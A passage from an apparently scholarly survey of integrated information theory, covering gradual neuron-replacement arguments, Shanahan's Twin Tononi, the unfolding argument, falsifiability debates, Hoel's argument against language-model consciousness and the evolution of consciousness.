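Chalmers calls the resulting position *nonreductive functionalism*. In our world, functional organisation determines experience, but it need not be the same thing as experience. He gives two reasons why the arguments can't establish more. Joe's situation and the dancing colours are implausible but not contradictory, so they may occur in worlds with other laws. The arguments also start from the observation that some brains have experience. They support the claim that if one system has experience, others with the same organisation do too, but they don't show that any physical system had to have experience.

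The arguments therefore don't count against the classic zombie. Nobody in a zombie world has experience, so no series of operations there starts with a conscious person whose experience could fade.

### What IIT predicts at each stage

According to *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018), the critic Cerullo pointed out in 2015 that IIT faces both of Chalmers's arguments. How serious the problem is depends on what replaces the neurons.

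If each chip is a single unit in IIT's sense, and no other grain has a higher φs, IIT implies, as Chalmers argues, that the patient's experience doesn't change at any stage. But a chip that is itself a small conventional computer may not be a unit. In that case it doesn't take the neuron's place in the main complex, and it still sends its neighbours the right signals, but only as part of the background.

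In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan describes a procedure that removes the brain's physical feedback as well. Tiny robots travel through the blood to the neurons and record how each one behaves. Each robot then replaces its neuron but only relays signals, sending the neuron's inputs to an external computer that simulates it and passing the results to the rest of the brain. Once the computer is simulating two connected neurons, the connection between them exists only in the program. Eventually the computer simulates the whole brain.

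Shanahan thinks Tononi and Koch are directly committed to gradual fading in this case, as Φ decreases to almost nothing. Under the theory's rules, the decline might be less smooth because the complex could also break into pieces. A rough calculation suggests the living tissue could stay connected until nearly the end. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses and 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons has about 1,200 synapses per neuron. If the robots chose neurons at random, the average remaining neuron would still receive about 120 connections from other living neurons after 90 per cent had gone, 12 after 99 per cent, and one after 99.9 per cent, which is around the point where a random network falls apart. But connected neurons don't necessarily form a single complex, and a real brain is not wired at random, so the break-up could come much earlier. Nobody has calculated φs for any stage of the process.

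Either way, IIT implies that there would be people like Joe. If the robots began with the visual areas, for example, the remaining neurons could form a complex with nothing corresponding to sight. The patient would be conscious but, according to the theory, blind. He would still correctly describe everything in front of him and say how vivid it looked.

### Twin Tononi

Shanahan next supposes that the patient is Tononi, who doesn't know about the operation. The resulting system, Twin Tononi, goes on defending IIT and insisting that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan revealing that his neurons are inactive and that a computer produces everything he says. He can doubt the scan, admit that he isn't conscious, or give up the view that such a computer has no experience. The scan is accurate, and he won't deny his own consciousness, because his words have the same functional causes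 as Tononi's, and Tononi calls his own consciousness the one fact he is absolutely certain of. So he will give up the view. The real Tononi must then say that his twin is wrong to believe himself conscious.

This shows what the twin would say but leaves open whether he would be right. Anyone who thinks the twin has no experience already expects him to claim that he does.

In another variation, the operation is reversible. Someone tortures the twin, and surgeons then switch Tononi's own neurons back on, adjusted to match the changes in the simulated ones. If IIT is right, the torture caused almost no pain, but Tononi now has vivid memories of it. He could consistently say that the memories are misleading and that having them is bad enough. Shanahan then offers him $10,000 to repeat the procedure, and promises to wipe every trace of the torture from the computer before surgeons switch his neurons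 back on. Someone who believed IIT would have little reason to refuse, but Shanahan suspects that not even its most dedicated and impoverished supporter would accept.

He is probably right, but refusing wouldn't show that the supporter secretly rejects IIT. Someone who was 95 per cent sure of the theory would still face a 5 per cent chance of real torture, which few people would accept for $10,000.

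Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is harder to answer. He argues that if someone *knows* she is conscious, her consciousness must help cause her claim that she is. According to IIT, she is conscious because her brain has a high Φ, but the value of Φ plays no part in producing the claim. He describes a system that, unlike a human brain, could calculate the Φ of any system, including itself. If digital parts replaced its neurons, this system would correctly report that it was no longer conscious.

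IIT's proponents can reply that the brain doesn't have to detect its experience as if it were a separate thing. If an experience is the cause-effect structure of certain neurons, then Tononi's experience helps to cause his words, since those neurons cause them. But the words would have been the same without it, because transistors cause his twin to say the same things. What people say depends on which experience they have, since someone who sees blue says "blue", but on this view it doesn't depend on whether they have any.

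Any theory that allows functional duplicates without experience has this difficulty. *On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) connects it with epiphenomenalism. If classical computer circuits cannot have experience, then replacing a brain region with such circuits might remove some qualia while the brain worked as before. Whether epiphenomenalism is tenable would then depend on whether these circuits can have experience, or at least produce it together with living neurons.

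Shanahan wants to keep IIT's idea of measuring how the whole and the parts of a brain influence each other, but drop its claims about what consciousness really is. He doesn't conclude that functionalism is true.

### Can a tiny change end an experience?

A supporter of IIT might reject the premise that experience can't vanish at a single step, since the theory predicts an abrupt change when the fibres joining the two halves of the brain gradually weaken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each half has a φs of 10 by itself and the whole brain has 10.1, so the whole brain is the complex and there is one experience. When further weakening lowers the whole brain's φs to 9.9, each half becomes a complex and there are two experiences. Tononi and Koch also describe the reverse, in which a device links two people's brains more and more closely until a single new mind replaces both of theirs.

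IIT answers Chalmers's complaint that any point at which experience was lost would be arbitrary, because the theory determines where the change happens, and φs changes only slightly there. Tononi and Koch also point out that physicists often state laws in terms of a maximum or a minimum. A soap film stretched between two rings settles into a shape that minimises its area, and if someone slowly pulls the rings apart, the film suddenly snaps into two flat discs. But the film passes through other shapes as it snaps, while under IIT there is nothing between one experience and two. The theory still needs a discontinuous fundamental law, and Chalmers can fairly say that we know of no others.

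Mogensen casts doubt on another of Chalmers's objections, that experience would blink on and off. Some evidence suggests that ordinary consciousness comes in separate frames with gaps between them. We wouldn't notice these gaps, because we wouldn't be conscious during them.

But even if sudden changes are acceptable, they don't rule out cases like Joe's. A brain undergoing replacement might lose its experience in several jumps, but after each jump except the last there would still be a complex with reduced experience, in a body that reported the full amount. The same mismatch would occur when a brain splits into two smaller minds, one in each hemisphere. A minimal change in the fibres between them would hardly alter what the patient says, so the speaking half would not mention that its experience had just lost the other half's contribution.

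Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez proposed a different model of sudden loss in 2024, which Mogensen discusses. They suppose that the vividness of experience, H, changes at the rate

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a suitable scale. Vividness is steady when the right-hand side is zero. Apart from H = 0, this requires L = H⁴ − H², which has no solution when L is below −1/4. At that limit H is still about 0.7. If L falls any further, the only steady value left is zero, so losing one more neuron destroys a vivid experience. Mogensen objects that we have no reason to think vividness obeys such an equation, and that H would still pass through all the values in between on its way to zero. Experience would fade after all, though possibly very quickly.

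### Could a rational person be so wrong?

If IIT can't avoid Joe, its proponents have to argue that he is possible. Chalmers relies on an empirical generalisation, that conscious beings who are rational and attentive can judge their own experience correctly. Tononi and Koch mention two apparent exceptions: sleepwalkers, who can speak though they probably experience nothing, and dreamers, who experience a great deal but can't report it at the time. But Joe's brain is organised like that of someone fully awake, not someone asleep. People with Anton's syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see, are a closer match to Joe. Chalmers replies that illness has impaired their reasoning, while Joe's is intact.

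According to Mogensen, Ned Block argued in 2023 that this reply begs the question. In Block's view, Joe's introspection is failing completely, and calling it healthy because it has the same organisation as ours assumes that only organisation matters.

Block's objection weakens the argument considerably. Everyone whose introspection we have checked had a brain made of neurons. Our observations fit the generalisation that rational conscious beings judge their experience correctly, but they fit a narrower one about beings with intact brains equally well. Anyone who accepts that a silicon duplicate could sincerely claim experiences it doesn't have should not be astonished that Joe, who has the same kind of organisation, also makes false claims about his experience. Chalmers's generalisation is simpler because it applies whatever the brain is made of. That counts in its favour, but much less than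 the absurdity he seemed to have found.

Mogensen tries to show that people who think consciousness requires living nerve cells can reject the argument without accepting that Joe is possible. Suppose that an experience is a particular pattern of activity across the brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it counts as *brain* activity. Similarly, if a bronze statue were replaced bit by bit with gold, at some stage it would be neither clearly bronze nor clearly not bronze. Halfway through the operation, it is indeterminate whether the patient has his original, vivid experience, but he definitely does not have a fainter one. So there is no stage at which a conscious person misjudges what he experiences.

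Some philosophers think that even vague words have sharp boundaries, though we can't know where they are. On this view, there must be one neuron whose replacement ends the experience. Mogensen argues that this is less strange than it sounds. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks repeatedly, pressing the pencil more lightly each time, the writing becomes fainter but the socks it describes stay just as bright, until the marks no longer form a sentence. An experience could likewise keep its full content while the physical process that carries it gradually weakens.

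The surgeons could also start with the neurons that encode vision, which might seem to leave a person who hears but unknowingly does not see. To exclude this, Mogensen assumes *holism*, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. The neurons for hearing would then produce no experience alone. Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts it, with some reservations. Some of the best reasons for rejecting it come from theories on which activity within the visual areas is enough for visual experience. If those theories are right, people may have experiences they can't report, which would undermine Chalmers's generalisation in another way.

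IIT's proponents can't use this defence. If φs is well defined, it has an exact value for every set of elements, so it is never indeterminate which elements are conscious. The content of an experience depends on the structure of the whole complex, so it changes as elements drop out instead of staying the same until the end. Once the visual neurons have been replaced, the remaining neurons may form a complex of their own, which according to IIT would have its own experience. A theory that ties consciousness to living tissue can therefore resist the argument more easily than IIT can.

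### Duplicates the argument does not reach

Every system in Chalmers's series has the same functional organisation, however strange the system is. Chalmers imagines replacing neurons with tiny people, then giving each person more and more neurons to look after until one person does all the work with the help of written records. He thinks experience would survive even this, as long as the marks on paper preserved the causal organisation.

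The series of neuron replacements does not include the look-up table. One could try to reach it by replacing each neuron with a small table of its responses, then merging neighbouring tables until only one remained. Behaviour would never change, but each merger would remove components, and with them some of the internal states that make up the person's thinking. Halfway through, we could no longer say the patient reasons as well as we do and is merely wrong about his experience, because his reasoning would be disappearing too. A supporter of organisational invariance can therefore accept that experience would fade in this case.

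Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, explains that the finished table would have experience under hardly any theory, because it has almost no internal organisation for a theory to apply to. It could count as conscious only under theories based on behaviour alone, which Hoel thinks face problems that may be insurmountable.

The unfolded brain is a harder case because it reproduces every firing of every neuron. But it has a separate unit for each neuron at each time step, so its components can't be matched one-to-one with the brain's. The two are therefore not functional duplicates, and Chalmers's principle does not apply. A functionalist could try to extend the principle by counting systems as equivalent if they would give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*,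 an earlier version of its theory did this, so it counted look-up tables, unfolded networks and networks with feedback as equivalent. The revised version also compares how systems' inner workings respond to interference, which allows these systems to differ.

The revised theory extends Chalmers's principle to simulations, provided that consciousness depends on this kind of internal organisation. Anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious must then name a relevant structure that it lacks. IIT's proponents can do so, because they hold that the structure must exist among the computer's physical parts. Gradual replacement is a problem for that answer, since they must accept that there could be people like Joe, but not for their view of the unfolded brain.

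## Could any experiment show that a duplicate lacks experience?

Classic zombies, if they are possible at all, could exist only in worlds without our psychophysical laws. Nobody will ever meet one, so people who think they are possible don't need a way to recognise one. A lawful zombie could exist in our world and be studied in a laboratory. One candidate is the unfolded brain, which repeats every firing of a person's neurons without any feedback. It would report a headache in the same words as the person, but according to integrated information theory (IIT), it would feel almost nothing. A researcher could open it up and confirm that its signals run only one way. But she could not test IIT's claim about the headache by questioning it, because it would give the same answers whether or not it was in pain.

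### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues turned this difficulty into an argument against a whole class of theories. They call a theory a *causal structure theory* if it makes experience depend on how a system's parts act on one another. IIT is one. Another is the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, according to which we consciously see something only when signals from higher visual areas return to lower ones. The argument has four premises:

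1. Scientists who study consciousness rely on physical measurements, which they base on what people report.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a feed-forward network with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell two such networks apart without examining their inner workings.
4. Scientists can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out how the brain produces it.

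Doerig and colleagues conclude that supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) face a dilemma. If supporters accept that a feed-forward network giving the same reports as a conscious person is conscious, IIT is false. If they deny it, no experiment could show that they are wrong, so IIT lies outside science. Doerig and colleagues call the denial circular, because the only reason to think the network is unconscious is that IIT implies it. A supporter of a rival version of IIT could use the same reasoning to call a different set of systems unconscious, and no experiment could decide between the two versions.

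Reports and theory can also disagree in the other direction. One could insert a device with an enormous Φ into a feed-forward network, followed by parts that exactly undo its effect on the signal. The outputs would not change, but the network's Φ could be made arbitrarily high. Under IIT, however, the experience would belong to the inserted device, not to the whole system that produces the reports. A harder case for IIT is a system that reports seeing a cat but, according to the theory, experiences the smell of ham.

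A physicalist can answer the classic zombie argument by denying that zombies are possible. Doerig and colleagues point out that supporters of IIT cannot give this answer, because the existence of feed-forward equivalents follows from mathematics. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, dispute this because a network with feedback can stay active without any input, as the brain does in dreams, and its output depends on its own state as well as its input. But an unfolded brain that starts in the same state as the person's brain avoids both objections until it runs out of copies of the network. Doerig and two colleagues have also restated their argument using a robot controlled by a computer simulation of a brain, and this version does not need the second premise.

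### When reports stay fixed and predictions change

The difficulty is not peculiar to feed-forward networks, as Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, showed. They describe a test of any theory of consciousness as a comparison. Researchers collect data o about a system. From the part of the data that concerns its inner workings, such as a brain scan, the theory predicts a range of experiences the system might be having, pred(o). From its reports or other behaviour, the researchers infer the experience it is having, inf(o). The theory fails the test if

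inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

which means that the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones.

The researchers could replace the system with a second one that gives the same reports but works so differently inside that the theory predicts an entirely separate range of experiences for it. They would still infer the same experience, because they rely only on the reports. That experience can't fall in both ranges, so the theory fails for at least one of the systems. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the inner workings can vary independently of the reports, such a substitution exists for every possible report. They conclude that either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong. The substitute could be an unfolded network or a computer running a suitable program, so the argument threatens almost any theory that bases its predictions on a system's inner workings.

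A theory can avoid mismatches between its predictions and people's reports by tying the two together. A behaviourist who says that being in pain is just acting as if in pain will never find a mismatch in any imaginable experiment, so no experiment can test her theory. A testable theory therefore needs some connection between inner workings and reports, but not one that guarantees that predictions match reports.

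Physicists can calculate the temperature of a gas from the motion of its molecules, then check the result with a thermometer, which responds to the temperature itself. Researchers who study consciousness have no equivalent of the thermometer, because brain scans and people's reports both come from the physical system, which would be the same in a duplicate.

The conclusion that "every inference is wrong" is milder than it sounds, because in this framework a rule such as "whoever sincerely reports pain is in pain" counts as wrong if it fails for a single system. Supporters of IIT can say that the rule holds for people and fails for unfolded brains. The theorem does not refute them, but it shows that they need a reason for trusting people's reports and not those of unfolded brains. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*,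 object that IIT's proponents accept behaviour as evidence in the laboratory, a standard by which IIT is false, but set it aside when they defend zombies, which makes IIT untestable.

### Using measurements of the brain

Johannes Kleiner had already objected on his own to the fourth premise, arguing that researchers can use measurements of the brain to test a theory without assuming the theory is true. Usher and colleagues, who agree with him, give an example. Suppose a theory predicts that human experience depends on feedback in a certain brain area. Experimenters could disrupt that feedback with a magnetic pulse and ask volunteers whether their experience changed, or try it on themselves. They could also strengthen feedback in someone in dreamless sleep and find out whether she begins to dream.

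This reply defends research on feedback in human brains well, but the evidence still comes from what the volunteers say or notice. Disrupting the feedback also disrupts the processing it does. If a volunteer then stops seeing a picture, the result fits IIT, but it fits equally well with a functionalist theory on which seeing requires that processing, however the brain does it. To separate the two theories, one would have to remove the feedback and keep the processing. The feed-forward implant for the brain's sound areas would do that, but the patient would still say he hears the rain whichever theory is true.

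Doerig and colleagues can therefore accept that feedback and consciousness occur together in people. They suggest that brains have feedback because it saves space, and that the processing it serves happens to vary with consciousness. On that view, a measure inspired by IIT could detect consciousness in human patients even if IIT is false.

Kleiner also argued that the premises prove too much, since they count against nearly every theory of consciousness. Usher and colleagues develop the point by applying the premises to functionalism. Different algorithms can produce the same outputs. For example, one program can sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items, and another by splitting it into smaller lists. If only inputs and outputs count as evidence, no experiment could reveal which algorithm a brain uses. Yet cognitive psychologists have learned a great deal about the brain's algorithms,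 partly by timing people's responses, so an argument that rules out this work must be flawed.

Much of this dispute is about global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to its other systems. A look-up table could give the same answers as a system with such a workspace. Doerig and colleagues reply that if we define the workspace by its function, the table has one too. Usher and colleagues answer that the two are alike only in outward behaviour, so this reply turns functionalism into behaviourism. Ganesh (2020) sides with the functionalists in *No Substitute for Functionalism* and claims to prove that no substitutions exist for a broad class of their theories. But a theory that gains this protection by tying its predictions to behaviour becomes untestable in the way that behaviourism is.

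The objection shows that IIT shares this problem with every theory that distinguishes between systems with the same behaviour, including the versions of functionalism that most functionalists would want to defend. But that doesn't make IIT's claim about duplicates any easier to test.

### Evidence from one's own experience

In *A reply to "the unfolding argument"* (2020), Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun defend causal structure theories. According to Usher and colleagues, these three, Larissa Albantakis and Niccolò Negro all object that the unfolding argument ignores first-person experience. If someone who is awake looks attentively at a bright picture, we can be confident without asking her that she sees it, because we know that we would see it in her place. Some experiments already don't rely on reports. When each eye receives a different image, perception alternates between the two, and researchers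 can track the alternation from involuntary eye movements.

Usher and colleagues think a report is good evidence of experience only if we have no reason to suspect a lie, the path from experience to speech is undamaged, and the speaker resembles us in relevant ways, such as brain structure. They hold that a feed-forward robot fails the last condition. But IIT's supporters and functionalists disagree about whether feedback is relevant, and a functionalist would say that the robot resembles us in every way that matters.

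Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, argue that science relies on measurement and that experience can be measured only through reports, brain activity and the relation between them. They add that integrated information theory (IIT) separates experience so completely from anything measurable that experience has no effects, a result they call "dissociative epiphenomenalism". We could then no longer trust what people say about their experience, yet IIT's axioms rest on such reports. They conclude that accepting IIT means rejecting its axioms.

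This last step needs more argument. IIT's supporters can say that each of us knows the axioms from our own experience, not from reports, and that people with human brains are usually right about what they experience. The theory does imply that an unfolded copy of Tononi, like Shanahan's Twin Tononi, would write down the same axioms and be mistaken, but it would contradict itself only if it implied that we are mistaken too.

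A researcher could not find out whether a feed-forward sound implant lacks experience by trying it on herself. Suppose surgeons fit her with the implant for a day, then reconnect her own tissue after updating it with everything the implant had learned. She would vividly remember the day's music whether IIT or functionalism is right. The memory would be false under IIT, as Tononi's memories of torture would be in Shanahan's story, and true under functionalism.

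### Testing in people and extrapolating

Tononi and Koch accept that some systems can't tell us whether they are conscious. They propose to test IIT in healthy adults, who can tell us, and to compare many conditions such as waking, sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. If the theory explains and predicts the findings better than its rivals, one could use it to draw conclusions about newborn babies, animals and machines. Albantakis reasons this way about the feed-forward robot. Studies of people suggest that consciousness needs feedback, while largely feed-forward structures such as the cerebellum seem to contribute nothing to it, so the best explanation of what we know gives little reason to think the robot is conscious. Usher and colleagues recommend testing theories only on people for now.

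Kleiner and Hoel oppose this restriction. Suppose an octopus behaved as if in pain and a theory implied that it felt none. If only human reports count, nothing the octopus does could be evidence against the theory. This is a fair objection to ignoring animals altogether, but a supporter of IIT need not ignore them. An octopus's brain evolved under many of the same pressures as ours, and nobody built it to reproduce human answers. Its behaviour can therefore count as evidence even if the behaviour of an unfolded human brain does not.

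They also warn that testing people instead of duplicates may not help, because experimenters could vary what a theory predicts about a human brain without changing the person's reports. IIT, for example, implies that disabling a silent neuron can change an experience. If an experimenter disables only neurons that would have stayed silent anyway, every other neuron behaves as before. The person says exactly what she would have said, yet IIT predicts that her experience has changed. One of the theory's most distinctive predictions about people is therefore as hard to check as its prediction about duplicates. Her reports could differ only if someone then asked her a question that would normally have made those neurons fire.

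Negro's work suggests that we could instead judge IIT by how well it fits the structure of experience. Kleiner and Hoel reply that this could replace experiments only if the theory followed uniquely from the nature of experience. Nobody has yet shown that it does, and critics have argued that other postulates fit the axioms as well as IIT's do. Even if IIT fit the structure of our experience, we still wouldn't know whether a system without that structure has some other kind of experience.

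### Hoel's argument about language models

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2026), Hoel has since used substitutions to argue that today's large language models are not conscious. He considers three systems with the same outputs: a language model whose connections no longer change, a feed-forward network with a single layer between input and output, and a look-up table. He thinks no informative theory could count the table as conscious, because the table consists only of its inputs and outputs. A theory that counts the model as conscious must therefore point to some property that the model has and the table lacks, such as its many layers. But one can remove that property without changing the outputs, so the theory fails by the argument from substitution. Since every testable theory that counts the model as conscious fails in this way, he concludes that the model is not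 conscious.

He extends the reasoning to functionalism. Every computable function has a shortest program that computes it. If a theory assigns this program a different experience from a longer program with the same outputs, a mismatch will arise. If the theory always assigns them the same experience, only the outputs matter, and the theory is a form of behaviourism.

The argument has two weak points. First, Hoel assumes that any untestable theory of consciousness is false. He defends this by saying that otherwise there would be no informative science of consciousness, but that would be unfortunate, not contradictory. Second, when a theory counts the model as conscious and the look-up table as unconscious, the mismatch arises because the table's fluent answers seem to show that it is conscious. Since Hoel himself holds that the table is not conscious, he should say that its answers are misleading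 and that the theory is right about it. He replies that we would need some independent reason to trust the model's answers and not the table's. That is a reasonable demand, but failing to meet it would only leave us unable to tell whether the model has experience.

Hoel expects people to escape the argument because they learn continually. A fixed table always gives the same reply to the same input, so it can't stand in for someone whose replies change as they learn. But an unfolded brain that passes along the strength of every synapse also changes its replies, so it isn't fixed in Hoel's sense. If a theory ties experience to lasting changes in the same piece of tissue, it will treat this machine and the person differently although they say the same things, which is the original problem. Hoel acknowledges that he has excluded only unchanging substitutes for a learning system.

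### What tests in people have found

The best-known measure inspired by IIT is the *perturbational complexity index*. Researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the head, record the brain's electrical response, and measure how much a compression algorithm can shorten the recording. A response that stays local or looks the same everywhere compresses well and scores low, while a widespread and varied response scores high.

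In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues calibrated the index on 150 people who could say, either at the time or after waking, whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. They then tested patients with severe brain injuries. Of the 38 diagnosed as minimally conscious, 36 scored above the cut-off, as did 9 of the 43 who had seemed to be in a vegetative state. Tononi and Koch recommend this kind of extrapolation from people who can report to people who can't. It is useful here because the patients' brains resemble those used for the calibration.

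The index is only a proxy for Φ. Barrett and colleagues point out that it reflects at most two of the six properties in IIT's axioms, and that the findings arguably fit global workspace theory too. But they doubt that anyone would have developed the index without some version of IIT.

Suppose experimenters disturbed one of the unfolded brain's sets as the pulse disturbs a brain, then recorded the activity of the following sets in turn. Because the machine repeats whatever the person's neurons would do, its response would be as complex as the person's and get the same score on the index. The best-tested measure inspired by IIT would therefore classify the machine as conscious, although according to IIT it is not.

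*Nature* published a larger test in 2025. Supporters of IIT and of global workspace theory agreed in advance on predictions that would distinguish the theories, and the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, collected the data. The 256 participants watched for particular targets among clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured brain activity with scanners, magnetic recordings and, in some epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull. IIT's supporters predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would carry the content of the experience and stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as the picture lasted. Global workspace theorists expected a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the picture appeared and another when it vanished.

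Both theories had mixed results. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, as IIT's supporters expected, but the sustained synchronisation did not appear. The frontal areas carried some information about what people saw, but less than global workspace theorists expected, and there was generally no second burst when the picture vanished. Neither camp gave up its theory. Hoel counts the project as a failure and complains that experiments have not eliminated a single theory of consciousness.

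The study tells us little about duplicates, because every participant was an awake human with ordinary feedback in the brain. It tested where and when the activity behind an experience occurs. IIT's supporters also did not calculate their predictions from φs, but assumed that the largest complex lies at the back of the cortex, where the connections look suitable. The missing synchronisation could therefore show that this assumption is wrong without refuting the identity between experience and causal structure, and finding synchronisation would not have confirmed the identity either. Like the magnetic-pulse studies, the experiment bears on the weak version of IIT and not on the strong one, which makes the claim about duplicates.

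### The quarrel over IIT's scientific standing

In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. *Nature Neuroscience* published both sides of the dispute in 2025. Critics writing as IIT-Concerned argued that the theory is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle, and that it spreads consciousness implausibly widely through nature. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the two sides hold different paradigms, since the critics assume that consciousness is a matter of the functions a system performs, while IIT starts from experience itself.

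The critics are right that no observation of a duplicate could confirm or refute IIT's claim that the duplicate has almost no experience. But a theory can have consequences that nobody can check. General relativity describes what happens inside a black hole, and no one who went in could send back a report. Physicists take the description seriously because they have tested the same equations elsewhere, on the orbits of planets and the bending of starlight. IIT's supporters could defend their claim in the same way if they had tested φs on brains, but so far they have calculated it only for small model systems.

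## Is a lawful zombie a heavier commitment than a merely possible one?

Supporters of IIT and of the conceivability argument both believe in zombies of a kind, but their commitments differ. Accepting classic zombies means giving up physicalism, or at least adopting Russellian monism, and makes it hard to say what experience does. IIT's supporters avoid these problems because they identify experience with a physical structure that has effects. But they have to accept that people could in principle build a machine that complains of a headache and feels almost nothing.

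### A claim about things that could exist

Believing that classic zombies are possible is no reason to expect one. Chalmers thinks a zombie world is possible but still expects a replica of himself to be conscious, so he would presumably treat the replica as he treats other people. IIT, however, has practical consequences. Suppose researchers emulate a woman's brain on a conventional computer, and the emulation begs them not to switch it off. Switching it off would harm nobody if Tononi and Koch are right about such computers, but would end a life like hers if organisational invariance holds and the simulated neurons count as components.

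Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, describe the harm that could come from misjudging whether an AI system has experience. If people wrongly believe that it does, they may give it resources and rights at the expense of humans and animals. If they wrongly believe that it doesn't, they may delete or punish something that suffers, perhaps in a great many copies. Mistakes about emulations would carry the same risks, whereas a mistake about classic zombies harms nobody.

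Scientists usually welcome risky claims, because a risky claim that passes a test is a good reason to believe the theory behind it. IIT's claim about duplicates is risky because it could be false of a machine that someone actually builds. But no test on the duplicate could show whether the claim is false, so the claim gives us no reason to believe IIT.

In other respects a lawful zombie is the lighter commitment. It differs from us physically as well as in lacking experience. Unlike the classic zombie, it doesn't require that physically identical beings could differ in experience, so a physicalist can believe in it.

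Different mechanisms also often produce the same output. An LED and an old filament bulb can give light of the same brightness and almost the same colour, but the filament has to reach about 2,400 °C to do so, while the LED stays below a tenth of that temperature. The similar light therefore doesn't show that the LED is as hot as the filament.

The comparison with a bulb leaves out the duplicate's claims about itself. The duplicate says it has a headache, and if it feels nothing, the match between its words and a real person's experience seems an extraordinary coincidence. But for an unfolded brain the match has an ordinary explanation, because the builders copied the neurons of a person who says "I have a headache" when she has one. A recording of her voice can likewise describe her headache accurately although the loudspeaker feels nothing. Nobody in a classic zombie world has ever had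 a headache, so its inhabitants' talk of headaches has no such origin. The match is therefore easier to explain for a lawful zombie than for a classic one, as long as there was a conscious original to copy.

### Why did evolution produce conscious animals?

No one copied our ancestors from earlier conscious beings, so their case needs another explanation. In *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, Flanagan and Polger (1995) defend *conscious inessentialism*, the view that any intelligent activity, even one we perform consciously, could in principle happen without consciousness. They were answering the philosopher Todd Moody, who had imagined a whole planet of zombies. He suggested that its inhabitants would never have come up with ideas such as dreaming or the problem of other minds by themselves. Their lack of experience would then show in their culture, even if no single zombie's behaviour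 revealed it.

IIT's supporters have to reject Moody's suggestion. Suppose the brains of an entire tribe were unfolded before anyone had a word for dreaming. The machines would go through every step by which the tribe later invented the word, but according to IIT they would have almost no experience. Supporters can still agree with Moody that no such tribe would arise naturally, since an unfolded brain that could run for even an hour would weigh thousands of tonnes.

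If creatures without experience could have done everything that our ancestors did, it is puzzling that evolution produced creatures with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Flanagan and Polger as writing that there were "as yet no credible stories" about why conscious creatures should have beaten very intelligent zombie-like ones. They say the hardest problem in the study of consciousness is explaining why it evolved.

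The evolutionary puzzle differs for each kind of zombie. Natural selection could never favour a conscious animal over its classic zombie twin, because the two would behave alike and leave the same number of offspring. But if Chalmers is right that psychophysical laws connect brains with experience, no such twins ever existed for it to compete with. The laws remain unexplained, but evolution raises no further difficulty.

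IIT allows that an animal with little feedback in its brain could actually have competed with one that had a lot, living in the same forest and eating the same food. IIT's supporters therefore have to explain why the animals with integrated brains won. This is an extra task, but they can look for the answer among the causes biologists normally study, such as how much food it takes to grow and maintain neurons.

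Dennett thinks the puzzle rests on a mistake. In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (1995), he compares consciousness with health. Nobody wonders why evolution produced healthy animals rather than animals with the same working organs and powers but no health. Health is nothing more than those organs and powers, and Dennett thinks consciousness is likewise nothing more than what our brains can do. Anyone who accepts this must reject both classic zombies and lawful zombies whose brains have the same capacities as ours.

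Dennett also argued that allowing non-conscious functional duplicates makes consciousness an epiphenomenon. *Zombies explained* (2000), a reply to him, argues that this does not follow. Surgeons can replace a heart with a mechanical pump, so circulation doesn't require muscle, but the muscle in a living heart still does the pumping. Similarly, experience could do something in us that another mechanism does in a duplicate. This analogy suits lawful zombies better than classic ones, because a classic zombie is a physical duplicate of us and so contains no other mechanism.

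Some philosophers and psychologists have looked for a function of consciousness in *blindsight*. People with damage to the visual cortex can sometimes guess correctly what is in a part of their visual field where they say they see nothing, but a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water there. This doesn't show that experience makes information available for reasoning and action, because the patients lack both the experience and the availability. An unfolded brain would reach for the glass, and IIT's supporters would say that it had the availability without the experience.

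### Simulated animals

Tononi and Koch take no position on what experience is for, and compare the question to asking what mass is for. But they claim to explain why brains with high integrated information evolved. An animal has a limited number of neurons and connections, and an integrated brain can fit more functions into them than one made of separate modules. Their evidence comes from *animats*, simulated animals whose small artificial brains evolve by mutation and selection.

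Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, gave each animat twelve on/off elements: six sensors, four internal elements and two that controlled movement. The animats had to cross mazes of parallel walls, each with one door. A signal in each doorway showed whether the next door lay to the right, but it vanished as soon as the animat moved on, so the animat had to remember it. The researchers evolved 64 separate populations of 300 animats for 50,000 generations. Across populations, more successful animats generally had more integrated brains. The rank correlation between success and the best measure of integration was 0.937, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

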